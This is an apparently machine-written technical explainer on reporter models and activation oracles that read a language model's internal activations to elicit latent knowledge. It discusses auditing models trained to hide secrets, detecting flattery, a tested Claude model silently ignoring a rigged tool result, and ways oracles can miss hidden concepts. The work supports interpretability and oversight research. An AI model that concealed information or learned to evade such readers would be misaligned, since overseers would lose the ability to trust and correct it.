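# Reporter models that translate a language model's internal states into checkable claims

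## What a reporter model is, and the problem of eliciting latent knowledge

A reporter is a language model that takes in the internal state of another language model, called the subject model, and describes in words what that state contains. If the method works, a person can learn things that the subject model has computed but not written, such as that it has classified its situation as a test, or that it reached an answer before it began its explanation.

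Asking the subject model directly takes less work and is often good enough. But a language model is first trained to predict how a text continues. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a project page from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, points out that people often write false things. The most likely continuation is therefore not always true. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) describes a hypothetical model that says breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, then calls this a superstition when someone asks whether it is true.

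Latent knowledge is information that a model holds internally, whether or not its output states it. It can be as mundane as the age group of a blog's author or the historical period of a book, both of which *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests for. Either could help a model predict the next word, but developers have probably not trained a chat assistant to volunteer them. At the other extreme, researchers have deliberately trained some models to keep a secret. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting such information out and having grounds to trust the result.

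### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers of fixed length. These lists, or vectors, then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update to each token's vector from that vector and the vectors at earlier positions, and adds the update to the vector. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

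Here, an activation is the residual-stream vector at one layer for one token. Qwen3-8B, an open model used in many of the experiments, has 36 layers, and each of its activations is a list of 4,096 numbers. A document of 1,000 tokens therefore yields 36,000 activations, so researchers have to choose which ones to read. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* uses the activation at layer 24, two-thirds of the way up, for a single token. Middle-to-late layers are a common choice because, roughly speaking, the vector there already contains a good deal of information about the context but is not yet mostly about which word comes next.

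The information in an activation lies in the pattern of its numbers, which rarely mean anything individually. The model computes the activation at each position only from that position and earlier ones, so an activation cannot contain information about later text except what the model has predicted.

### How a copy of the model reads an activation

Engineers usually build a reporter by copying the subject model and fine-tuning the copy, which means continuing its training on a new task. This task replaces embeddings, the normal input to a language model's bottom layer, with other vectors. The model's design allows this as long as the vectors are the same length as the embeddings.

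Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, do this in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). Their copy receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description of a vector, with a placeholder token where the vector belongs. They replace the placeholder's embedding with the activation, multiplied by a constant, and the copy writes the description. The method has access only to this one vector, not to the original text.

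Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, insert the vector a little higher. Placeholder tokens pass through the first two layers as usual, and the subject model's activation v then joins the placeholder's own activation h:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The bars stand for the length of a vector, so v arrives at the same size as h whatever layer it came from. Their prompt also gives the layer number and ends with a question, such as whether the sentiment of a film review is positive. This kind of reporter, an activation oracle, answers what the user asks, whereas the Anthropic one gives an unprompted description. (Vocabulary varies. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) writes "monitored model" for the subject model and "reader" for any method that turns one of its activations into text.)

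The copy needs fine-tuning. Ordinary models have some ability to describe vectors that researchers inject into them, but when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started from a plain copy, it produced nonsense because it had never received a late-layer activation in place of an embedding. They also found that a large constant multiplier works best. They guess that a large vector passes almost unchanged through the copy's early layers until it reaches a depth where the weights can use it, though they have not studied this closely. That would also explain why a copy is a sensible starting point, since some of its layers could already process such vectors.

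The training signal can come from answering questions with known answers, reconstructing the activation from its description, or distinguishing matched pairs of activation and claim from mismatched ones.

### One report, from input to output

Take Claude Opus 4.6 as the subject model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave it the opening of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and took the activation at the line break that follows, two-thirds of the way up the model. Their reporter turned this vector into five short paragraphs. The useful unit for judging such a text is the claim, one statement that can be true or false by itself. The paragraphs contain claims such as these:

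- The text is a short, humorous verse. (It is verse, and fairly silly.)
- Somebody in it grabs a carrot. (True.)
- The text has a header that reads "Foolish poetry!" (False. There is no header.)
- The verse is heading for the word "rabbit", perhaps by way of "habit".

The last claim is interesting because the word "rabbit" does not occur in the prompt, and Opus 4.6 went on to write "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The reporter seems to have detected a plan for the rhyme before the subject model had written any of the second line.

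The reporter could also have inferred the rhyme without reading a plan from the activation. It began as a copy of the same model, so it might have needed only the information that a verse about a carrot had just ended a line with "grab it". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a reporter may infer things the activation does not encode, and they ran a test that bears on this. They edited the report, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrot" with "cheese". A second model, trained to turn descriptions back into vectors, converted both versions, and the researchers added the difference between the two vectors to the subject model's activation at the line break. When the added difference was large enough, the "rabbit" endings disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common ones, though the method worked only about half the time and some of the verses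 came out garbled. The result links the report's wording to what the subject model does next, but it doesn't prove that the model had a plan because, as the researchers also note, the added difference might simply make the word "mouse" more likely everywhere.

### How a linear probe differs

The older tool for the same job is the linear probe. It answers one fixed question with a number. To build one, a researcher collects activations from cases where the answer is known, for example true and false statements, and fits a weight for each number in the vector. The probe's score for a new activation h is

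s = w · h + b

where w is the list of weights, w · h means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up, and b is a constant. A standard squashing function then turns s into a value between 0 and 1. A researcher who wants to ask something else has to find new labels and fit a new probe.

Much of the early evidence that models have latent knowledge to elicit came from probes. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites two such results. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) could predict from a model's hidden states whether a statement was true, even when the surface text was misleading. Burns and colleagues (2022) used a method that needs no labels to find directions in activation space that carry truth-related information.

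A reporter can take any question that can be put into words, or no question at all, which helps an investigator who does not yet know what to look for. It may also pick up information that the subject model stores in a form no weighted sum can extract. But it can make up details, such as a "Foolish poetry!" header, which a probe has hardly any room to do. Reporters are also slow. Anthropic's writes around 500 tokens for each activation, and its makers consider it impractical to run on every token of a transcript much longer than ten thousand tokens.

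### Probability, likelihood and log-likelihood

p(c | h) denotes the probability of a claim c given an activation h. A reporter assigns a probability to each token it might write next, and the probability of a whole claim is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a three-token claim has token probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the claim has probability 0.09. Products of hundreds of small numbers are awkward to handle, so researchers work with logarithms, which turn products into sums. The natural log of 0.09 is about −2.41, which is the sum of the logs of the three token probabilities.

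Likelihood is the probability of an observation under a hypothesis, and it measures how well the hypothesis accounts for it. When a researcher trains a reporter on a correct answer, the answer is the observation and the reporter's current weights are the hypothesis. Training adjusts the weights to raise the log-likelihood of the answer. The researcher can also treat the activation h as the observation and the claim c as the hypothesis. The likelihood is then p(h | c), the probability of the activation if the claim is true.

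The two directions, p(c | h) and p(h | c), are easy to confuse, and what separates them is the base rate, the frequency with which a claim is true before anyone reads an activation. Some invented numbers show how. Suppose that a certain pattern of activation turns up in 6% of blog posts by teenagers and in 2% of posts by everybody else. The likelihood ratio for "the author is a teenager" is 6 / 2 = 3. Bayes' rule says how to use it:

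p(c | h) / p(not c | h) = [ p(h | c) / p(h | not c) ] × [ p(c) / p(not c) ]

If teenagers write one post in ten, the odds that a teenager wrote a given post are 1 to 9 before we see the activation. The activation multiplies those odds by 3, which gives 3 to 9, or a probability of 25%. So the activation is evidence for the claim, but the claim is still probably false. A reporter that ignored activations and always answered "not a teenager" would be right 90% of the time.

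Activations are continuous, so p(h | c) is a probability density. Its value depends on the units, which is one reason to work with ratios. If activations are normally distributed around a predicted vector, with the same variance in every direction, the log-likelihood of an activation is a constant minus a multiple of its squared distance from the prediction, so minimizing that distance maximizes the likelihood.

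### The guarded vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gave ELK its name and standard example before any of these reporters existed. It set out the problem for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Paul Christiano's research organisation. In the example, an AI system operates a vault that protects a diamond, because the vault's many sensors and machinery are too complicated for a person to operate. The system's core is a predictor, a model that takes the camera's view and a possible sequence of actions and outputs a video of what the camera would show afterwards. The system searches through many action sequences for one whose predicted video looks good to people.

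Some sequences produce a good video without keeping the diamond safe, by swapping it for a fake or tampering with the camera. In *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens. The person watching the video sees a diamond either way. But to predict the video correctly, the predictor had to infer that a photograph would end up in front of the lens, so the information the person needs is somewhere in its internal state.

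In the 2021 proposal, the reporter is a second output, or "head", attached to the predictor. It shares the predictor's computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. People misjudge the scenes that matter most, so they can't supply correct training answers for them. The obvious plan is to train the reporter on scenes simple enough for people to be sure what happened, and hope that it also answers correctly in the hard ones.

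Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this plan might produce. The direct translator converts the predictor's representation of the situation into human terms. Suppose the predictor keeps track of what occupies each point in space, while a person thinks in coarser terms, with the diamond in the vault, in the robber's bag or out of the country. The direct translator finds the points where the diamond is and reports which of the person's options they fall under. The human simulator uses only the predicted video and the actions to work out what a person would conclude, and gives that as its answer. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* compare how the two reporters answer whether the diamond is still on the pedestal in a pair of cases with identical video.

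| Predicted video | What happens in the vault | Human simulator | Direct translator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diamond on pedestal | The diamond stays | Yes | Yes |
| Diamond on pedestal | A thief takes it and hacks the camera | Yes | No |

Training cannot distinguish the two reporters if every scene in the training set is like the top row. The labels come from people who watched the video, and in the scenes the researchers selected, what people believe matches what happened. Both reporters therefore give the labelled answer every time and get the same loss, the score that training tries to reduce. Adding more scenes of the same kind does not help. The two reporters would answer a scene like the bottom row differently, but a person labelling that scene from the video would write "yes", the same wrong answer that the human simulator gives.

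Each systematic labelling error is therefore an example that the human simulator fits and the direct translator doesn't. According to ARC, if the direct translator takes 10,000 examples to learn, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 is clearly tolerable, but with many more errors than that, training could start to favour the human simulator.

The argument shows only that the labels don't determine which reporter training finds, so something else must, and training might not find the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which reporter training would find, but they wanted a method that works even in the worst case, so they rejected any method that had one plausible way to fail. They also see some reason for hope, because the predictor already represents what is happening in the scene, and translating that representation may be the most natural way to answer.

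The same problem arises when a model learns to judge whether computer code is correct from a human engineer's labels, an example used in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026). Even if every label is right, the model may have learned to predict either correctness or the engineer's verdict. The two differ only on code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to find. The paper proves more generally that no training method based only on a model's behaviour can guarantee honest answers.

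When a reporter reads a language model, a person sees the prompt and the reply instead of the video. A human simulator would recover this text from the activation and answer as a sensible reader would. Its answers are correct whenever the text contains all the relevant information.

### What a claim can be about

ARC's questions were about the world, such as whether the diamond is there. Reports on language models mix claims about the world with other kinds of claims, which causes trouble because different facts make each kind true.

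One transcript from Anthropic's testing of Claude Opus 4.6 can illustrate all of them. A user asks the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer is 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model answers 491 and doesn't mention the conflict. A reporter that read activations near the end of this exchange might claim that the tool returned 492, that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool, and that the correct answer is 491.

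The claim that the tool returned 492 is about the input text. It is true if the text up to that token contains that result, which anyone with the transcript can check. Claims of this kind are often close but wrong. For a passage on Korean historical records, the Anthropic reporter named a specific chronicle, the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", which fits the subject but does not appear in the passage.

The claim that the model had already worked out 491 is about the subject model's internal state, and it is harder to say what would make it true. Showing that the activation encodes the number isn't enough. After a model reads a sentence about a moon made of cheese, its activations will encode a cheese moon, but this doesn't show that the model represents the sentence as true. Christiano and colleagues admit that they have no formal definition of knowledge and offer informal signs instead. Some feature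 of the model's computation should track the fact reliably, and the model should do better at its task because the feature tracks it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could look for similar signs in the arithmetic case. They traced which internal features influenced the final answer and found that features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, before any tool call. These features influenced the answer more strongly than the tool's result did. But they concede that no ground truth is available for a claim such as "the model believes this is a test".

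The claim that 491 is the correct answer is about the world, and arithmetic makes it true regardless of what any model computes. Friedl and colleagues explain the difference between the last two kinds of claim using truthfulness and honesty. An answer is truthful if it matches the world, and honest if it gives the value that the model treats as most probable. They show that, in suitable conditions, a capable enough model with enough information will be truthful whenever it is honest. When a model is mistaken, though, its honest answer is not truthful. A direct translator aims to give the subject model's honest answer, so if the subject model has the diamond in the wrong place, even a perfect direct translator will report that wrong place.

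A false claim about the world may therefore mean that the reporter misread the activation, or that it read the activation correctly and the subject model was wrong. A true claim may not come from the activation at all. A reporter that began as a copy of the subject model has the same general knowledge in its weights, so it can state that Paris is the capital of France whatever vector it receives. To test whether the reporter has read the activation, an experimenter needs cases where it could not get the answer any other way.

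## Training a reporter on questions with known answers

The simplest way to train a reporter is to use questions with known answers. An engineer runs the subject model on a text, saves the activations from one of its layers, and pairs them with a question and its correct answer. The reporter receives the activations and the question, and training raises the probability it assigns to the correct answer. The answers are hard to get because nobody can read what an activation contains just by looking at it. The engineer has to infer the answers from something else, usually the text the subject model was reading or its later behavior.

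### The loss and a worked example

In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) named the task of answering open-ended questions about activations and proposed a training method for it, Latent Interpretation Tuning. In an example from the 2026 conference version, a prompt tells the subject model to imagine it is a pirate and then asks what colour the sky is. The reporter is asked how the assistant will speak, and the answer is "Like a pirate".

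Let h stand for the activations, q for the question and a₁, …, aₙ for the tokens of the answer. The loss is

L(θ) = − Σₜ log p_θ(aₜ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, q, h)

where θ stands for the reporter's trainable weights. This is the answer's log-likelihood with the sign reversed. The sum covers only the tokens of the answer, so the reporter gets no credit for predicting the question.

Suppose the answer is "Like a pirate", which has three tokens, and the reporter at first gives them probabilities of 0.30, 0.80 and 0.05 (invented numbers). The loss is 1.20 + 0.22 + 3.00 = 4.42. If training raises the probabilities to 0.60, 0.95 and 0.70, the loss falls to 0.92. Only the word "pirate" depends on the activations. A reporter can learn without using the activations that answers to such questions often begin with "Like a", and part of the fall in the loss comes from that.

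Most projects freeze the reporter's original weights and train a small addition to them, called a low-rank adapter (LoRA). The adapter adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix W. Karvonen and colleagues use a rank of 64 for activation oracles. At that rank, the adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 524,000 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. The adapter also saves memory, because the reporter with its adapter switched off is the subject model again, so the same weights can produce the activations and then read them.

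If training worked perfectly, p_θ(a | q, h) would equal the frequency of each answer among training examples with that question and those activations. These frequencies depend on the base rates in the training set. If half the authors in the training set are teenagers, the reporter learns to give "teenager" a probability of 75% for the pattern that triples the odds of a teenage author. Where teenagers write one post in ten, the correct probability is 25%. When the activations contain nothing about the answer, the reporter minimizes its loss by giving each answer its base rate as its probability. A reader cannot tell the resulting guess from an answer based on the activations, because both have the same wording.

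### How LatentQA produced its data and what it gained

Most prompts don't make a model behave distinctively, so Pan and colleagues put an instruction, the "control", before the user's message. They wrote some instructions by hand and had OpenAI's o1-preview model generate more, expand each one into a short dialogue, and write questions and answers about it. In one dialogue, the instruction asks for a touch of triumphant hubris, the user hesitates over some ambitious goals, and the assistant boasts about how easily it surpassed its own goals. The reporter must then predict how the model would talk about past difficulties. The full set has 16,732 items: 4,670 about goals, 3,359 about personas, and 8,703 about information supplied in the prompt.

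A reporter that received activations from the instruction itself could more or less recover the instruction's words from them. In part of the data, Pan and colleagues therefore supply only activations from the messages that follow. These still contain traces of the instruction because attention, the mechanism that lets a model use earlier tokens, has carried some of its information forward.

The answers describe what the instruction asked for, which is not always what the subject model did. Pan and colleagues noticed this, so they worded the instructions more forcefully and had o1-preview, which follows instructions better, write the assistant's replies. The answers then fit the dialogue, but the subject model is now reading replies that another model wrote, so the labels don't describe anything the subject model did.

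To test the reporter, the researchers gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a phrase naming something, such as an athlete, and asked the reporter a factual question about that thing. None of these questions occurred in training. The figures are percentages of correct answers, averaged over activations from the first 15 layers.

| Question | Linear probe | Patchscopes | LatentQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Currency of a country | 17.7 | 24.3 | 86.9 |
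| Country a food comes from | 5.1 | 36.2 | 68.9 |
| Position an athlete plays | 75.9 | 51.0 | 65.2 |
| Sport an athlete plays | 53.8 | 28.9 | 90.4 |
| Company behind a product | 58.9 | 28.0 | 71.5 |
| Constellation of a star | 17.5 | 24.6 | 39.2 |

Patchscopes, an earlier method, uses a copy of the model with no further training. It inserts the activation into an unfinished sentence, such as one about a country's official currency, and the copy completes the sentence. The trained reporter beats Patchscopes by 38.2 percentage points on average and the probes by 32.2.

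The reporter's lead over the probes is less impressive than it looks. Pan and colleagues took the probe figures from an earlier paper, and a probe has to extract the answer from the activation. The reporter only has to identify LeBron James from the activation, and can then get his sport from its own weights. Patchscopes has the same advantage, so the reporter's lead over it is better evidence of the value of training.

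Hidden personas make a better test. An assistant has secret instructions to pretend to be a famous person, and the reporter reads activations from the user's messages. GPT-4 gets the text of the whole conversation without the instructions. The reporter beat GPT-4 by 18.7 points when the candidates were 25 scientists, and by 2.7 points with an easier list. The user's messages are the same for every persona, so the reporter must have got the information from the activations.

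### Activation oracles and more varied data

Karvonen and colleagues kept LatentQA's questions and added two much larger sources, for about a million examples in all.

| Training task | Examples | Typical question | Source of the answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System prompts (LatentQA) | 64,000 | What is the assistant's tone? | The model that wrote the dialogue |
| Classification | 336,000 | Is this statement true? | Seven labelled datasets |
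| Context prediction | 600,000 | What were the previous ten tokens? | The text itself |

Context prediction needs no labels. The reporter gets activations from a stretch of web text or chat and must produce the tokens just before or just after it. The classification questions cover topics such as sentiment, verb tense and whether one sentence contradicts another, with roughly equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers. When every activation came from the same position in the text, the reporter generalised badly, so Karvonen and colleagues varied the position. They also dropped LatentQA's method of inserting activations by replacement, because at the layer they preferred, the vectors at the placeholder positions had grown 100,000-fold during training. Adding the activation at a matched size fixed this.

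They then tried the oracles on four auditing tasks unlike anything in training. In three of these, the subject model conceals a word, the user's gender, or an encoded instruction. The oracles matched or beat the other methods that read a model's internals on all four tasks, and they matched or beat every method tested on three of the four.

The fourth task shows how far from the training data an oracle can work. The researchers fine-tuned models on bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports, mixed with ordinary chat. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on a harmless prompt, a request for a joke, then subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and asked the oracle to describe the difference. An AI agent turned the oracle's answers into a hypothesis, which a grader marked from 1 to 5. The oracle and an earlier method that needs tuning for each task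 both averaged 2, the score for identifying the topic but not that the advice was bad. Most of these models behaved normally outside their topic, so 2 may be close to the highest achievable score, and the tie doesn't show which method is better.

More varied data helped in most cases. Ten of twelve pairings of a model with an evaluation had their best result with all three training tasks. When Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned open models on invented facts about fictional people and gave the oracle only a name, the untrained copy recovered about 5% of the facts and the full oracle about 14%. Adding tasks also added examples, so the researchers ran another comparison on Qwen3-8B in which they held the total at 400,000 examples and gave 60% of it to context prediction. Most scores rose, even though the oracle was trained on far fewer labelled questions. Results improved further with a million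 examples.

### Better questions: the June 2026 recipe

The oracles were disappointing outside the original tests. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* describes oracles giving answers too vague to be proven wrong and confidently making up details when the user pressed for them. It also argues that many apparent successes came from text inversion, in which the oracle recovers nearby text from the activation and answers from that text.

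In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) partly blame LatentQA's questions. Many ask for details that the activations probably don't contain, which trains the oracle to guess. To replace them, they took reasoning that the subject model had written and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split it in two. Claude then wrote a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the words of the first part but might be answerable from the subject model's activations on that first part.

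They scored oracles on AObench, their set of eleven tasks, adjusting the scores for chance. The original recipe scored 0.244. The new questions alone raised this to 0.310, the largest single gain. Keeping the old questions but using the subject model's own writing for context prediction gave 0.274. Reading five neighbouring layers instead of one added about 0.05, and doubling the strength of the inserted activation added a little more. All the changes together gave 0.435.

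Bauer and colleagues describe their oracle as only marginally more capable but substantially easier to use. It follows instructions better, and its score for specific answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205, which is still low. Doubling the injection strength raised the score for avoiding hallucinations from 79% to 85%. The new training questions and several AObench tasks both concern the subject model's written reasoning, so some of the improvement may come from practice on similar material. In one early run, a copy that received the preceding text instead of the activations did about as well, though Bauer and colleagues don't consider that run strong evidence.

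Oracles trained on narrow tasks regularly matched linear probes but never clearly beat them, so it seems even more likely that LatentQA's 32-point lead came from the reporter's general knowledge. Reinforcement learning, with an AI judge rewarding specific and plausible answers, improved some scores and worsened others because the judge could not reliably distinguish good answers from bad. When asked whether the subject model was flattering the user, the original oracle answered "no" so often that its accuracy was 50%. This was partly a threshold problem, since its score for "yes" minus its score for "no" was higher for a random flattering case than for a random honest one 83% of the time.

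### Labels from the subject model's own behaviour

Besides being difficult, the new questions in the June recipe have the advantage that their answers depend on what the subject model went on to write. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi et al., 2025), from the research lab Transluce, had already taken labels from the subject model's behaviour. Its fine-tuning data consists of messages that hint at something about the user, such as marital status. The subject model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, answers several questions about each user, and the message stays in the data only if the answers consistently imply the same thing. The label is then at least something the model acts on, even if it is a noisy guide to the internal state.

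Their reporter also has a bottleneck. An encoder compares each activation a with 32,768 learned directions, or "concepts", and keeps only the 16 strongest:

a′ = W_emb · TopK(W_enc · a + b)

W_enc contains the directions, TopK sets all but the largest scores to zero, and W_emb turns what remains back into a vector. The rest of the reporter, the decoder, receives only a′ and the question. The encoder never receives the question, so it has to pick out concepts useful for many purposes. Before the fine-tuning, the encoder and decoder train together on web text. The subject model reads 32 tokens, the encoder gets activations from the last 16, and the decoder predicts the next 16.

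After at least 36 million tokens of this preliminary training, the compressed reporter identified users' gender and age about as well as a LatentQA reporter with the full activations, even though the fine-tuning had left out both attributes. The compression makes the reporter perform worse on some tasks. For one type of jailbreak (a prompt that tricks a model into giving a harmful answer), removing the bottleneck more than tripled the rate at which the reporter recognised what the model was about to do.

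A user can check which concepts contributed to an answer. For example, Llama often wrongly ranks 9.11 above 9.9. The reporter mentioned dates or times in about 30% of such cases, and concepts related to dates were among the most active in over 90%. Earlier research had found that suppressing neurons for dates corrects the mistake, which independently supports the reporter's claim. The reporter's explanation for refusals is more surprising and has much less support. When Llama refused harmful requests, the reporter cited legal liability about half the time, and a matching concept was active in 48 of 50 cases. But the automatic description of that concept also covers full stops and references to future events, so its activity is weak evidence about why the model refused.

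### One reporter for several subject models

All of these reporters are copies of the model they read, so each new subject model needs a new reporter. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) reduces this work by putting a small trainable network, called an adapter, between the subject model and a shared reporter. The adapter converts the subject model's activation into a sequence of vectors that the reporter can process as if they were word embeddings.

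In the first of two training stages, the reporter stays frozen while the adapter learns to produce vectors from which the reporter can reproduce the text that led to the activation. In the second, the adapter and reporter train together on about 950,000 questions and answers, using a LoRA for the reporter. To read another subject model, an engineer can keep the reporter and its LoRA unchanged and train only a new adapter.

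The results suggest that a reporter can do nearly as well when it comes from a different family than the model it reads. On BERTScore, which measures how close an answer's meaning is to the reference, a Llama-3.1-8B reporter scored 0.379 reading activations from the same model. A Qwen3-4B reporter, half the size, scored 0.369 on the same activations, and 0.346 when it reused a LoRA trained to read another model. A 4-billion-parameter reporter for a 12-billion-parameter model also took less than half as long to train as a full-size copy.

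The evaluation questions all concern the content of an input text of at most 64 tokens, such as its topic or the profession of a person in it. The results therefore show that a foreign reporter can recover the content of a text, but not whether it can recover a plan or a belief. Karvonen and colleagues cite earlier work in which models explained their own computations better than a different model could. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* also includes a control experiment in which the activations were removed. The fine-tuned reporter still did far better than an untrained one on classification-style questions, because it had learned what answers usually look like, but it did much worse on specific facts than it had with the activations.

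### Choosing layers, tokens, size and labels

The safest layers to read from are in the middle of the model or somewhat later. Pan and colleagues did best reading from layer 15 of Llama-3-8B's 32 layers and inserting at the very bottom of the copy, though inserting at layer 7 was almost as good. Karvonen and colleagues got poor results from the first tenth of the model. On the secret-keeping tasks, reading halfway up the model worked better than reading three-quarters of the way up, and Bauer and colleagues found that performance on their own benchmark peaked 62% of the way up. *Reading Between the Layers* argues that information can also be spread over several layers, and its multi-layer oracles beat single-layer ones on unfamiliar classification tasks. In *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), every layer of the subject model feeds into the matching layer of the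 oracle. Training slows down when extra layers make the input longer, and Bauer and colleagues think that one well-chosen layer gives most of the benefit.

A reporter usually answers better when it receives activations from more tokens. When asked why a model was about to revise its reasoning, the original oracle averaged 1.26 out of 5 with only the last activation and 2.10 with the last 50. Bauer and colleagues also found that hallucinations fell roughly in proportion to the number of positions supplied. But a reporter can more easily reconstruct the text from a long run of activations, so Karvonen and colleagues used single activations for two-thirds of their classification examples. A researcher who wants to know whether a particular activation contains something also has to supply that activation alone.

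Larger reporters tend to read activations more accurately. In *Universal Activation Verbalizer*, increasing the reporter from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters raised BERTScore from 0.323 to 0.388 on the same activations. LatentQA's accuracy on hidden scientists rose from 12% to 92% between 1 and 8 billion parameters, but the subject model grew as well. A larger reporter also has more background knowledge, so it can guess more from a slight hint. Training time is seldom the obstacle. An oracle for Qwen3-8B takes about 10 hours to train on one H100 processor, and *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) reports about 36 hours on a newer B200 for the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6. Qwen3.6's components are named differently, so without a fix the LoRA would have reached only a quarter of the layers that pass information between tokens.

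The version of the subject model that supplies the training activations also matters. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracle only on activations from the original models, then used it to read fine-tuned ones. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) keeps the rest of that recipe but takes the training activations from models taught to hide a word, which can make the oracle miss the hidden concept.

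The source of the labels matters most, and every source has a drawback. Text supplies unlimited answers, but Bauer and colleagues warn that the loss on context prediction can keep falling while the oracle learns only surface patterns. Another source is explanations of sparse autoencoder features, which are recurring patterns that a separate network finds in activations. These explanations label a direction in the model instead of a text. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) trains on explanations that meet a quality threshold. Karvonen and colleagues spent about $1,000 on 45,000 explanations and dropped the idea after mixed results.

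Datasets of true and false statements are easy to build, and their labels accurately describe the world, but not always what the subject model believes. If the model believes a false statement, the label trains the reporter to contradict that belief, which the reporter can do only by using its own knowledge. Labels based on the subject model's behaviour avoid this problem, and the recipe in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* devotes a quarter of its examples to predicting responses and reasoning steps. However, these labels can't cover anything the model successfully hides.

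## Training a reporter by reconstructing the activation

Training on questions requires somebody to supply the answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoid this by taking the training signal from the activation itself. One model describes the activation in words, a second model tries to rebuild it from those words alone, and a description counts as good if the rebuilt vector is close to the original. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the method, explains that the distance between the two vectors is used because it can be measured, while nobody can check a description of an activation directly.

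An autoencoder is a network that learns to convert its input to a restricted code and then reproduce the input from that code. Without the restriction, the network could copy the input (Šekrst and Geld, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*). In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), the code is a few short paragraphs of English.

Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt proposed the Consistency Lens, a design similar to Anthropic's, in 2023. Slava Chalnev independently built what he called cycle-consistent activation oracles at about the same time as the Anthropic team built its system. Cycle consistency is the idea, taken from translation, that a sentence translated from English to French and back should come out roughly the same. Chalnev's system translates an activation into text and back, and like Anthropic's it is trained first with supervised learning and then with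 reinforcement learning. Anthropic's version differs in some details and works on much larger models.

### Three copies of one model

The method uses three copies of the subject model. The first stays frozen and supplies the activations. The second becomes the reporter, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the verbalizer. The third becomes the reconstructor and keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation, so for layer 24 of Qwen3-8B it has 24 of the model's 36 layers.

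The reconstructor reads the description inside a fixed prompt that presents it as a summary of some text. Its last remaining layer produces a vector u at the final token of this prompt, and a learned matrix M and vector c turn u into the reconstruction:

ĥ = M · u + c

The vector u is the model's state after reading a prompt about a summary, whereas the original activation h comes from the middle of some other text. Šekrst and Geld explain that such vectors lie in different regions of the same space, and that this last step's matrix and vector map one region onto the other.

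### Reconstruction error and the fraction of variance explained

Write AR(z) for the vector that the reconstructor produces from a description z. The loss is

L = E ‖h − AR(z)‖²

where E means the average over activations h and over the descriptions that the verbalizer writes for them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale every activation to length 1 first. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* writes the loss as 1 − cos(AR(z), h), which is half the squared distance when both vectors have length 1. The descriptions therefore get no credit for conveying how long the original activation was, only its direction. (A likelihood, p(h | z), could also serve as the basis for the loss.)

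The raw error is hard to interpret because activations have a lot in common. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always produced the average activation h̄ would already be partly right. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) uses that strategy as its zero point:

FVE = 1 − L / E ‖h − h̄‖²

A made-up example has two activations of two numbers each, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their mean is (0.5, 0.5), and each lies at a squared distance of 0.5 from it. If the reconstructions are (0.9, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.8), the squared errors are 0.10 and 0.08, which average 0.09, so the FVE is 1 − 0.09 / 0.5 = 0.82. If the verbalizer swapped the two descriptions, the average error would be 1.29 and the FVE would be −1.58, far below the 0 that guessing the mean would give.

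An FVE of 0.7 means that the reconstructions have 30% of the squared error that guessing the mean would have. It doesn't mean that 70% of the claims are true, because the score compares vectors rather than claims, as Šekrst and Geld point out.

### One training step

Each step has three parts:

1. Draw a batch of activations and sample several descriptions of each from the verbalizer.
2. Adjust the reconstructor's weights to reduce the squared error of its reconstructions.
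3. Give each description the reward r(h, z) = −‖h − AR(z)‖², and adjust the verbalizer's weights to make descriptions with higher rewards more likely.

The reconstructor's update is ordinary regression from descriptions to activations. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because a description is a sequence of discrete words, which can't be changed by tiny amounts to see how the error responds, as regression requires. The verbalizer affects the loss only through how likely it is to write each description.

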